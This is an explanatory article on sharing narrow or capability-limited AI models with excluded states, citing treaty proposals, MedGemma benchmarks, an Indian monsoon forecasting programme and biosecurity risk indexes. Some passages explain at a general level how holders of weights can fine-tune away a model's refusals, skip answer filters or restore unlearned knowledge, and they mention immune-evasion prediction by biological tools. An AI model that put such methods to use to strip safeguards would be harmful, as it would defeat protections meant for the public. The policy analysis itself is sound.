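# Sharing narrow or capability-limited AI models instead of general frontier weights

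## What would be shared, and why not the full model

Limited-model sharing is an idea in international artificial intelligence (AI) policy under which the companies and governments that hold the strongest AI systems would give other states models to keep, but with narrower or reduced capabilities. A health ministry might receive a model that only reads X-rays. A university might receive a smaller version of the best system, or a general model whose developer had removed its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The idea is part of a wider discussion of AI benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits.

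As of January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, the companies building the most advanced general models were mainly in the United States and China, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Most governments are excluded states, meaning that they neither hold a frontier model nor have a say in the company or project that does. Limited-model sharing depends on whether some version of a model is useful enough for an excluded state to accept and limited enough for the holder to hand over.

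### Weights, general models and fine-tuning

A current AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's abilities depend almost entirely on the weights. The program is often public and differs little from one model to the next.

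To train a model, developers start with random weights, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

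This process produces a general-purpose model when the text covers nearly everything. The same weights can then translate contracts, write software and explain organic chemistry, whether to a student or to someone who intends harm. Scher and colleagues stress that a large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. The same opacity makes it hard to remove one subject from a finished model, because knowledge of that subject isn't stored in a separate part of the weights. A narrow or domain-specific model is limited from the start. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence but cannot draft a letter.

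Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of new examples. A ministry might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes in a local language so that nurses can use it. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on a few thousand harmful questions paired with compliant answers, so that it stops refusing such questions. Both use the same training process, and anyone who has the weights can do either.

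### Why nobody can watch or recall a copy

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without connecting to the developer or sending anyone a record of their questions. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can read requests, block some answers and close accounts. The provider can't do any of this when someone runs their own copy. A filter that screens answers is a separate program, which the recipient can choose not to run. The model's tendency to refuse certain questions is stored in the weights, so it is shared with them, but fine-tuning can change it.

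Recall fails for a plainer reason. A recipient who gives back a drive has shown only that one copy came back.

Scher and colleagues face this problem in their own draft treaty, which is about as restrictive as any plan the field has produced. They count between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025 whose training used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They concede that preventing people from using these models is not feasible, because developers have openly released the weights of many of them. They do consider it feasible to prevent large modifications by monitoring chips. Their draft would put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection, and would forbid further training of older models beyond 10²³ FLOP.

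This would work against a state that wanted to improve an old model substantially, but it would do less against small changes. The draft lets anyone carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. That is about a week's work for 16 H100s, by the draft's estimate, and about one three-hundredth of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning that restores a withheld ability would escape notice if it stayed below that limit. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on the recovery cost, meaning the computing power, data and skill needed to restore what the developer removed or left out.

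Chips that restrict their own use might one day limit what recipients can do with shared weights. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), a plan for a US-led coalition, calls such mechanisms speculative and says that nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced adversary. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that versions able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five more years to develop. For now, a holder who gives away weights should assume that the recipient, and anyone the recipient passes them to, can use them in any way their equipment allows.

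### The dilemma

Excluded states have good reasons to want AI and to be unhappy with the present terms. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets under the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are on course for 2030. Yet a leading chatbot subscription, at the January 2025 price of $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average yearly income per person in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. Governments also want some control. If hospitals, schools and tax offices run on a foreign company's service, the company or its home government can raise the price or switch it off. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, therefore ask the G7 group of rich democracies for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Durable access is much easier to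 promise with a model file than with a service that the provider can end.

Holders see the same file as a hazard, partly because it could be misused. A general model good enough to help a vaccine laboratory may also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous or find vulnerabilities in a power grid's software. A recipient might also build on the weights to compete with the giver, or pass them to a third country. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave an agreement and keep the computing hardware and weights it had received. In O'Keefe's view, sharing therefore has to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, name the fact that AI has both civilian and military uses among the reasons governments restrict its spread. They are just as wary of what recipients get when sharing does happen,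 because gifts on the giver's terms can deepen dependence and leave the balance of power unchanged.

The policy debate has tended to polarize. A United Nations Foundation white paper (UNF, 2026) describes one camp that wants careful control of frontier development and another whose priority is to end the shortages of capacity and infrastructure that hold back the Global South. Limited models look attractive because they seem to offer something to both camps.

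Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which helps explain what the holder of a frontier model is afraid of losing. Benefit-sharing provides goods that leave the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to shift it. Justen counts sharing frontier weights as power-sharing, along with sharing offensive weapons or a veto over how the leading project uses its models. Justen admits that the line is blurry, since a large enough stream of money also becomes power if the giver cannot stop it. In these terms, sharing a limited model is an attempt to give a permanent benefit without shifting the balance of power.

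Justen observes that a benefit that is easy to revoke requires more trust in the giver, because the recipient must believe it will continue. A recipient that holds the model file on its own machines doesn't need that trust to keep using the model as delivered. It does need it for updates, and the field moves so fast that a model without them loses much of its value within a year or two.

It is less clear how much a holder could ask for in return. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a state to make a concession as large as giving up its own advanced AI programme. China, for example, could stop work, then see the United States pull ahead and find that the promises were worthless. If Justen is right, limited models suit modest bargains with states that have no frontier programme to give up, which includes most excluded states.

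### Who proposes narrow models outright

Justen's post lists nine things that a US holder could vary when sharing a model: whether the model is general or narrow, which generation it belongs to, how far training and filters restrict its answers, how closely the holder monitors use, whether the holder can revoke access, how much computing power comes with it, what other ingredients are included, such as data or expertise, how fast and in how many copies it may run, and how much the holder discloses about how it was made. Justen reasons that highly capable general models are harder to evaluate, so a holder could instead share narrow ones for healthcare or supply chain management. Justen also suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the frontier, which might still be better than anything on the open market if the leading states come to keep their best systems to themselves.

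Justen's list does not separate measures that work only while a provider runs the model from those that still work once the recipient holds the weights. Monitoring, revocation, answer filters and speed limits all need a provider who runs the model. Anyone who wants to give states a model of their own can use only the remaining measures, which are choosing a narrow model, choosing an older one, and training restrictions into the weights. The recipient can attack those restrictions by fine-tuning.

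Justen also imagines giving competitors narrow defensive models in exchange for promises to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal frontier weights. Justen acknowledges that states expecting to be rewarded for slowing down would have a perverse incentive to speed up first.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international project a monopoly on advanced AI, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else, and letting narrow models flourish outside the project. The project would itself begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, similar to AlphaFold, and distribute the results to all member states after checking them for safety. Members would mostly receive information, such as a candidate drug, and not necessarily the model that found it. This is safer for the project but leaves members dependent on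 its choice of problems. The paper also warns that if the project published ways to get the same ability from smaller systems, others could apply those methods to the largest models and make them much stronger.

Scher and colleagues provide for narrow AI in their draft treaty. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP but allows the treaty's technical body to make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general judges safe. An exempted project could exceed the limit under supervision or expect routine approval for a mid-sized run. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. The draft's restrictions on research are also meant to allow safe and beneficial narrow models.

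This kind of exemption gives permission to build, which helps those who already have chips, data and engineers. The paper mentions access to AI infrastructure as an inducement for states to join, but it does not say that anyone would give them a finished medical model. For an excluded state, the clause matters mainly as evidence that people who fear general AI enough to want it halted for decades still consider some narrow AI safe to allow.

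### Who only leaves room for them

Dennis and colleagues come closest among the rest. They sort benefit sharing into three approaches (sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money) and identify basic digital infrastructure and AI applications that serve the Sustainable Development Goals as promising, low-risk and ready to begin now. But an application such as a crop-advice service could run on a narrow model, a general model that anyone can download, or a frontier model in a data centre. The proposal doesn't specify where the limit would be. If only the app were limited and it ran on a full general model, sharing the weights would give recipients all of that model's capabilities.

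They also raise the objection that sharing may be redundant because the market is already spreading the benefits. Any offer of a limited model has to answer this objection. When they wrote, leading chatbots were available in most countries, and the best freely downloadable (open-weight) models were relatively close to the best closed ones. An excluded state would compare the shared model with those open-weight models and would have little use for it if it performed worse.

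*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies, including a Frontier AI Collaborative meant to widen access. This partnership of governments and companies would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers serve badly. According to the paper, commercial products tend to lack these users' languages, reflect values foreign to them, cost too much, and give too little access for building local tools. The proposal is based partly on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. Membership could also reward states for accepting AI regulation.

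Ho and colleagues argue that if the most powerful systems are general, have dangerous uses and spread easily, the Collaborative can hardly share their benefits without also spreading the danger. Limited models are supposed to avoid this problem, but the remedies they propose are institutional: a clear mandate, controls on where the weights may go, and perhaps the exclusion of states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. A technology suited to underserved communities could well be a narrow model, but they do not say so. They also doubt that access is the main thing poor countries lack, since schooling, infrastructure and local firms matter at least as much, and that doubt applies to a free medical model as much as to a frontier one.

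Members of O'Keefe's coalition, whose name recalls the American nuclear programme Atoms for Peace of the 1950s, would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems from non-members. The proposed benefits are subsidised use of frontier models already deployed by companies, help in tailoring models to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local people, and cash, but not narrow models. However, in discussing regulation, O'Keefe suggests that the framework should not apply at all to a model that evaluators find to lack seriously dangerous capabilities. A limited model that passed such a test could be shared freely across borders, provided that the evaluators had also tested what it could do after fine-tuning.

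Two further texts are more general. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on redistributing economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer conflicts with non-proliferation unless the technology can be shared without the dangerous capabilities. A limited model is meant to make this possible, but the abstract does not specify any type of model. An article in a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), requires the parties to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but does not specify what form those benefits should take.

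The case for sharing narrow models also depends on how far general ones advance. The Windfall Trust, which argues for a bigger push on AI for lower-income countries, notes that if AI soon performs nearly every economically relevant task, poor countries will have less need for new capabilities made for them and will need more access to the general system and a share of the wealth it produces. A diagnostic model would still save lives then, but it would be a much smaller part of what the excluded state was missing.

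### Four kinds of limited model

Since only the weights are shared, any lasting limit has to be built into them. Developers can broadly do this in two ways. They can prevent the model from acquiring an unwanted ability by training it on one field, keeping it small, or leaving chosen material out of its training data, which is called data filtering. Or they can train a full general model and then remove the ability, which is called unlearning. Small models are often made by distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger model's outputs.

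The kinds of model differ in tamper resistance, meaning how well the limit survives when someone who has the weights changes them. The last column of the table gives the resistance expected from how developers make each kind, before any experiment. It covers only whether the limit holds, and a model limited to one field can still be dangerous in that field.

| Kind of model | How developers make it | Where the limit sits | Who could remove it |
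|---|---|---|---|
| Built for one domain | They train it on data from a single field, such as weather records or protein structures | In what the model takes in and puts out; it has never had other abilities | Almost nobody, since making it general means training a new model. If the developers adapted a general model instead, anyone able to fine-tune may bring the general abilities back |
| Smaller or distilled | They train a model with fewer weights, often to imitate a larger one | In its size and the amount of training behind it, so that it is weaker across most subjects | A holder with a lot of computing power and good data, or with a stronger model to imitate; the small size still sets a ceiling |
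| Unlearned | They train a full general model, then alter it so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge | In a late change to weights that once carried the knowledge | Possibly anyone who holds the weights and can fine-tune them, if traces of the knowledge remain |
| Trained on filtered data | They leave chosen material out of the training text | In a gap in what the model has learned | Someone who has the missing material and can train the model on it, or perhaps just supply it along with a question |

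## Models built for one domain

A "medical model" can be a program that only grades photographs of the retina, or a chatbot with extra medical training. The grading program has no other abilities to restore, but the chatbot can usually still write software and translate contracts, and anyone who has its weights gets those abilities too. A health ministry might be content with either, but a developer that wants the model to stay limited to medicine has to know which kind it is sharing.

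### A weather model and a protein model, step by step

*How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025) describes NeuralGCM, a weather model from Google Research, as a combination of traditional physics-based modelling and machine learning. The model starts from the temperature, wind and humidity at each point on a three-dimensional grid around the globe at a given moment. The physics part solves equations for how air and heat move between grid points, and a neural network estimates what happens at scales too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. The model adds the two results to get the state of the atmosphere a short time later, then repeats the process from that state until it has a forecast for days or weeks ahead, including rainfall.

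Developers train a weather model's neural network much like a language model, using past weather instead of text. Forecasters then run the trained model repeatedly with small random differences. If 12 out of 30 runs show heavy rain in a given week, the raw forecast is a 40% chance. AIFS, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses no physics equations and learns the whole forecast step from data.

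AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, takes a string of letters, one for each amino acid in a protein. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. When two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. The network alternates between these aligned sequences and a table of every pair of positions, improving its estimate of how each pair is arranged in space. A final stage converts the table into three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms and gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

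Neither model takes in or produces text. To turn NeuralGCM into an assistant, an engineer would have to replace its inputs and outputs with text and then train the network on language from scratch. The existing weights were trained to simulate the atmosphere and would not help, so the recovery cost would be about that of training a new language model. Anyone able to afford that would do better to download an open-weight language model and improve it.

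That protection covers only abilities outside the model's field. A recipient can still fine-tune a weather model to predict local rainfall better, because that task is close to what the model already does. This is a concern with biological design models, because their field includes dangerous uses.

AlphaFold shows that a developer can sometimes share a model's outputs without sharing the model. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have put more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. A laboratory that studies a neglected parasite can look up one of its proteins in a web browser, without needing chips to run the model. The benefit is harder to measure than the access, because a structure is an early step in drug research and the laboratory still needs equipment, money and years of work to make use of it.

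### What MedGemma keeps from its base model

MedGemma is a family of open-weight medical models from Google Research and Google DeepMind. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how they built it from Gemma 3, Google's general open-weight family, using the versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights.

For the 4B version, the developers first fine-tuned the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. They trained it on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, most of them small patches from tissue slides. These pairs made up only 2% of the training mixture. The rest was the encoder's original data, which the developers kept so that the encoder would not get worse at ordinary pictures. They then resumed training the language part from Gemma 3's weights, with medical images as 10% of the mixture and Gemma's original data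 as the rest.

In the last stage, the model learned to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions, about 200,000 of which the larger model had written. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on medical images with accompanying text. The text-only 27B version skipped the image stages and went through only this last one.

This procedure doesn't deliberately remove any ability, and it mixes in old data to prevent accidental losses, which mostly worked. On MMLU Pro, a hard exam across many academic subjects, the 27B version scored 60.2%, compared with 67.5% for Gemma 3, and the 4B version scored 39.1%, compared with 43.6%. On an easier multilingual exam, the 27B version was almost unchanged, at 74.5% compared with 75.1%, and the 4B version gained a point. The developers reasonably present the retained general ability as an advantage, because an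 application may need to follow instructions and deal with many kinds of user. For example, a nurse describes a patient in ordinary language, which a model without general language ability could not interpret.

From a security standpoint, sharing MedGemma is close to sharing Gemma 3 with medical knowledge added. Some of that knowledge is close to sensitive subjects. On a set of multiple-choice virology questions, the 4B version's score rose from 42.8% to 53.0%. These are student exam questions and don't measure skill at making anything dangerous. Still, the gain illustrates that developers may call a model "medical" because of the knowledge they added, without having removed any.

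The weights are also easy to adapt further, which is much of their value to a recipient. The 4B version initially scored only 32.8 out of 100 at sorting patches of bowel tissue by type, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. After one pass through a set of labelled examples, it scored 94.5. The developers also trained the 27B version to answer questions about health records, using 42 artificial patient histories, and its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.6%. A ministry could likewise train the model on its own forms and common diseases. It could also build on the model's existing general abilities to train it on subjects unrelated to medicine.

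### How specialists compare with general models

The *MedGemma Technical Report* compares the MedGemma models with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, two of the strongest general models of mid-2025. Higher scores are better. The chest X-ray scores account for both missed findings and false alarms across five conditions, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | MedGemma | Gemma 3, same size | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
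|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions (27B) | 87.7 | 74.9 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Harder specialist questions, text only (27B) | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 | 54.6 |
| Simulated consultations (27B) | 56.2 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 65.8 |
| Chest X-ray findings (4B) | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| Diabetic eye disease (4B) | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 | no result |
| Skin conditions (4B) | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 | no result |

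Extra medical training brought a fairly small text model close to the frontier on standard exam questions. It helped much less on the hardest questions, where o3 scored more than twice as high. A state that accepted the medical model instead of a general frontier model would lose the most in difficult cases that need long reasoning across several branches of medicine, which are also where a hospital without specialists most needs help.

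On image tasks, the smaller specialist model often scored higher. The eye result probably exaggerates its lead, because MedGemma was trained on nearly 200,000 retinal photographs from the same collection as the test images. The chest X-ray result is more convincing, because the developers had not used the collection behind that test to build the model. On skin conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nine points higher, even though MedGemma was trained on more than 50,000 skin images. So specialised training data helps, but it doesn't always make up for a model being much smaller.

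Google ran all these tests on its own product, and general models have improved a lot since mid-2025. A 4B specialist model may no longer read X-rays better than the best general system, and general models' lead on hard text questions may well have grown.

MedGemma 4B has other advantages that don't depend on whether it outperforms general models. The most compute-intensive general model in the comparison took 500 times as much computing to run as MedGemma 4B. The small model can also work offline, and it stays the same until its owner changes it, so a hospital can test it once and know that it will behave the same way next month. Its developers recommend it to users who need these things, and large models to those who need the best broad performance.

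Exam scores are also a poor measure of how well a model would perform in patient care. In a more realistic test, one radiologist compared MedGemma's reports on 306 chest X-rays with the originals by human radiologists, knowing which were which. In 81% of cases, MedGemma's report would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one. But only 49% of its reports on abnormal X-rays were as good as the originals.

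Tuberculosis screening software does one narrow task. It scores a chest X-ray for how likely the disease is, and people who score above a chosen threshold get a laboratory test. It doesn't write reports or suggest treatments, and it couldn't be turned into a chatbot. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted such software in place of a human reader for screening people aged 15 or over. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary laboratory test, while a missed case may go untreated, so health services can set the threshold low and use the laboratory tests to rule out the false alarms. Even a model this narrow can be very useful in a country with few radiologists.

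### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture used narrow AI to forecast the start of the monsoon and texted weekly forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that the messages went out in five regional languages.

Farmers in India want to know when continuous rain will begin where they live, because seed sown after an early shower can die in the dry spell that follows. Public forecasts gave them either a date for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, or a few days' notice. After hearing that the monsoon had reached Kerala, farmers often waited until it reached them, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. By then it can be too late to change crops or plant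 more land.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems and one physics-based system from ECMWF to choose models for the programme. The study compared each model's predictions of when the rains would start in past years with rain gauge records. In the main monsoon zone of central India, from 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. Beyond 15 days, most lost their advantage. The physics-based system was among the best, but the sample was too small for a firm ranking.

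The case for AI here is therefore mostly that it needs less computing power. AI models can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics chip, while physics-based systems need thousands of processor-hours, Outlook Business reports. That matters a great deal to a weather service without a supercomputer. Masiwal and colleagues note that a forecast for tomorrow in a low-income country is sometimes worse than a forecast for next week in a rich one.

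Their study also gives a practical reason for wanting weights. The researchers had the weights of the open models, so they could test them on Indian weather back to 1965, well before the years most of the models had trained on. FuXi-S2S was the one model they could not run themselves. Only three years of its published forecasts fell outside its training period, so they could not tell whether its poor probability scores reflected a real weakness or bad luck. A government with a copy of a model can check it against its own records before anybody relies on it, while one with hosted access could run such tests only as far as the provider allowed.

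### Why the AI models were not enough

The two chosen models, NeuralGCM and AIFS, were not good enough to use alone. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that a forecast must improve on what a farmer already knows, and a farmer in late June knows whether the rains have started. The historical average date ignores this. They therefore built a baseline that updates as the season goes on:

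P(start next week, given no start yet) = P(start next week) ÷ P(no start before today)

Based on the historical record for one region at about 18° north, the rains have a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by 26 June, the chance is 42%. These figures imply that about 21% of starts come after that date (9% divided by 42%). A forecaster could therefore beat the fixed 9% figure and still tell farmers less than they could work out for themselves from seeing whether the rains have started.

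At lead times beyond one week, the AI models did not meet this standard on their own. The team combined their forecasts with the updated historical odds using a regression, a statistical method that here estimates from past years how much weight to give each. The weights differ from week to week, so the AI forecasts can count for more in the near term and the historical odds for more later on. The weights also depend on the season, so a predicted wet spell counts for less at a time of year when such spells usually turn out to be false starts.

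Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each week's forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the rains started that week, 0 if they didn't). Lower scores are better. Across 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast scored about 15% better than the updated baseline one week ahead. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks. For 1965 to 1978, years the team had not used to fit the method, the gains were smaller and lasted to three weeks. The AI models had trained on much of the 2000–2018 weather, which could have inflated the main result, although the researchers found no sign that the models did much better in those years.

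The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast because it reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and by 29 May had begun a stall that lasted more than two weeks. The combined forecasts, which the team archived publicly as it issued them, had a Brier score about 20% better than forecasts based on historical dates alone.

Delivery went less smoothly. The forecasts covered 28 two-degree squares, each roughly 220 kilometres from north to south, so villages with quite different weather got the same message. In seven squares, the rains had started, by the team's definition, before any forecast went out. The team left those forecasts out of its accuracy figures, which is fair as a test of the model, but farmers in those squares still got the news late.

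### Whether the farmers gained

Accurate forecasts are useful only if people act on them. According to Agri Times, call-centre surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar found that 31% to 52% of farmers had adjusted planting decisions such as when to sow. Without a comparison group, such figures can't show how many farmers did so because of the forecast messages.

Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment in the state of Telangana. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, an insurance offer or neither. They used a seasonal forecast from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which gives about 40 days' notice, rather than the AI combination of 2025. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, summarises the experiment in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. The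 100 forecast villages had 497 households in the study, and the 100 villages that received neither had 495.

Farmers who got the forecast ended up with expectations 27% closer to the predicted date than those of farmers in the comparison villages. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they had thought cultivated 22% less land. Those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers who had already expected the predicted date changed nothing, as one would expect if the forecast caused the other farmers' changes.

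The effect on income is less clear. Severe floods hit the area that season. On farms that did not flood, profits fell by about $341 among farmers who had received bad news and rose by about $493 among those who had received good news, but both estimates are imprecise. Overall, this cheap intervention raised food consumption per person by 7% and slightly raised a broader index of welfare, by 0.06 standard deviations.

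Aitken and colleagues show mathematically that a cautious farmer can be better off with an accurate forecast and still earn less on average, for instance by paying for drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. They conclude that researchers should measure whether farmers change their decisions, because one season's harvest can't show how well a farmer has managed risk. They assume that farmers understand the forecast correctly. Measuring decisions also doesn't give a finance ministry a figure for the return on its money.

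The Telangana trial makes it plausible that the 2025 messages helped farmers. It doesn't show how much, because researchers in the trial visited households to deliver a single prediction, while the ministry texted weekly probabilities. The forecast was also extremely accurate in the year of the trial. Tests on the past fifty years suggest that it is right about 73% of the time, and nobody has measured how a wrong forecast affects the same farmers' trust.

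### "Small AI" and what it needs

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for affordable tools that do a practical job on everyday devices such as phones. It argues that countries short of computing power, data and skilled people can benefit from such tools now, before they can build or run large models. Farmers in the monsoon programme needed only an ordinary phone, which fits this idea, but the models ran centrally.

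However, a holder deciding what to share should distinguish small models from narrow ones. "Small" refers only to cost and hardware. MedGemma 4B can run on modest equipment but is still a general language model. A tool can therefore meet the World Bank's description without being limited in any way that matters for security.

Even cheap models need a way to reach users. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in countries with fewer computers, less internet access and weaker mobile coverage may gain less from AI. Human channels can be just as limited. J-PAL reports that fewer than 10% of farmers in the Telangana trial area had been getting weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers. A second programme in the state plans to send voice notes and pictures as well as text so that farmers who read poorly can use the advice, according to Evidence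 Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

A lack of local data is a bigger obstacle in medicine than in weather forecasting. India had 124 years of rain-gauge records, but Aitken and colleagues found that their combined forecast was almost as good with far fewer years, so the method may work in places such as East Africa. A medical model has no physics to make up for missing data. MedGemma's training data included about 183,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams but only 1,003 from a pan-African set. Its developers tested it on 25 African questions, so each answer changed the score by four points. Their skin test used patients from the United States. A health ministry in West Africa could not judge from these results how well the model would work in its own clinics, and would have to collect and label local cases to find out.

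That work needs trained staff, and so did nearly every step of the Indian programme. Meteorologists and economists defined a start of the monsoon that mattered to farmers, tested seven models, found that the AI forecasts fell short and fixed them. Others held focus groups to find wording that farmers would understand. In SciDev.Net's *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, said that expansion also needs resources to produce forecasts in real time and distribute them at scale. India's strong weather agencies have developed their own AI-enabled model, which covers 16 states. A country without such agencies could receive the same files but have nobody able to judge whether the forecasts were better than a farmer's own guess.

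## Narrow models that are dangerous in their own field

A weather model is safe to share because it is hard to turn into anything else and the dangerous abilities all lie outside its field. A model trained on virus genomes isn't made safe by being unable to write software, because someone who wants to make a virus more harmful doesn't need that ability.

### What biological design models do

Biological design models learn patterns in DNA, proteins or other molecules. They use those patterns to predict what a molecule will do or to propose new ones. A drug company might use one to look for an antibody that binds more tightly to its target. Gene therapists use others to redesign the harmless virus that carries a replacement gene into a patient's cells, so that the immune system doesn't destroy the virus before it reaches them.

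Evo 2 is a large, openly available model of this kind. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built it with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. It resembles a language model whose alphabet is the four building blocks of DNA. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it learned to predict the next letter by training on 9 trillion letters of DNA from organisms across all domains of life. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so a mutation to which Evo 2 gives a very low probability is often harmful. These probabilities can help a geneticist interpret a patient's DNA or a breeder choose between animals.

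Evo 2 can also generate new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports on 285 designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. When researchers built and tested them, 16 stopped the growth of the intended bacteria but not of unrelated strains. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

The same skills can be used to protect or to harm. A vaccine developer wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape the antibodies people already have, so that the next vaccine can cover those mutations. Someone who wanted to spread a virus through a vaccinated population would want the same information. Similarly, knowing how a fungus overcomes a crop's defences helps a plant breeder protect the crop, but it could also help someone attack it.

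Developers can train a chatbot to refuse some requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot refuse because they do not represent intent. They take in a sequence, which is the same whoever typed it. Any safeguard has to come from the training data or from controls outside the model.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that an attacker with a design on a computer would still have to get the materials, make and test the agent, and release it, with practical barriers at every stage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the gravest warnings rest on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. That is a good reason not to treat every biology model as a weapon, but it is less reassuring to a holder deciding whether to give away weights,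 who can't take them back if later evidence shows more danger.

### How many tools are risky

In September 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts, then sorted them into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen traits. The team picked out 367 tools that might be at the frontier of their category and narrowed those to 57 for close assessment. They gave each of these a combined score based on how far its capabilities could help with misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

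Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were rated "Red", the highest level of concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* notes that several of these could, for example, predict mutations that help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

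The 23% covers only tools the team chose because they were advanced, so it doesn't describe biological software in general. The index is also only an initial screening. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools, but most developers don't do such testing themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black cite an estimate that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases came with safety tests.

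The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and many biological tools need only modest computing power to build. Righetti and colleagues give the example of Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, which three graduate students built in four months. A state denied a particular model might therefore download a similar one or build its own. This weakens the case for withholding ordinary tools, but a tool that depends on data nobody else has would be much harder to replace.

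### What Evo 2's developers left out

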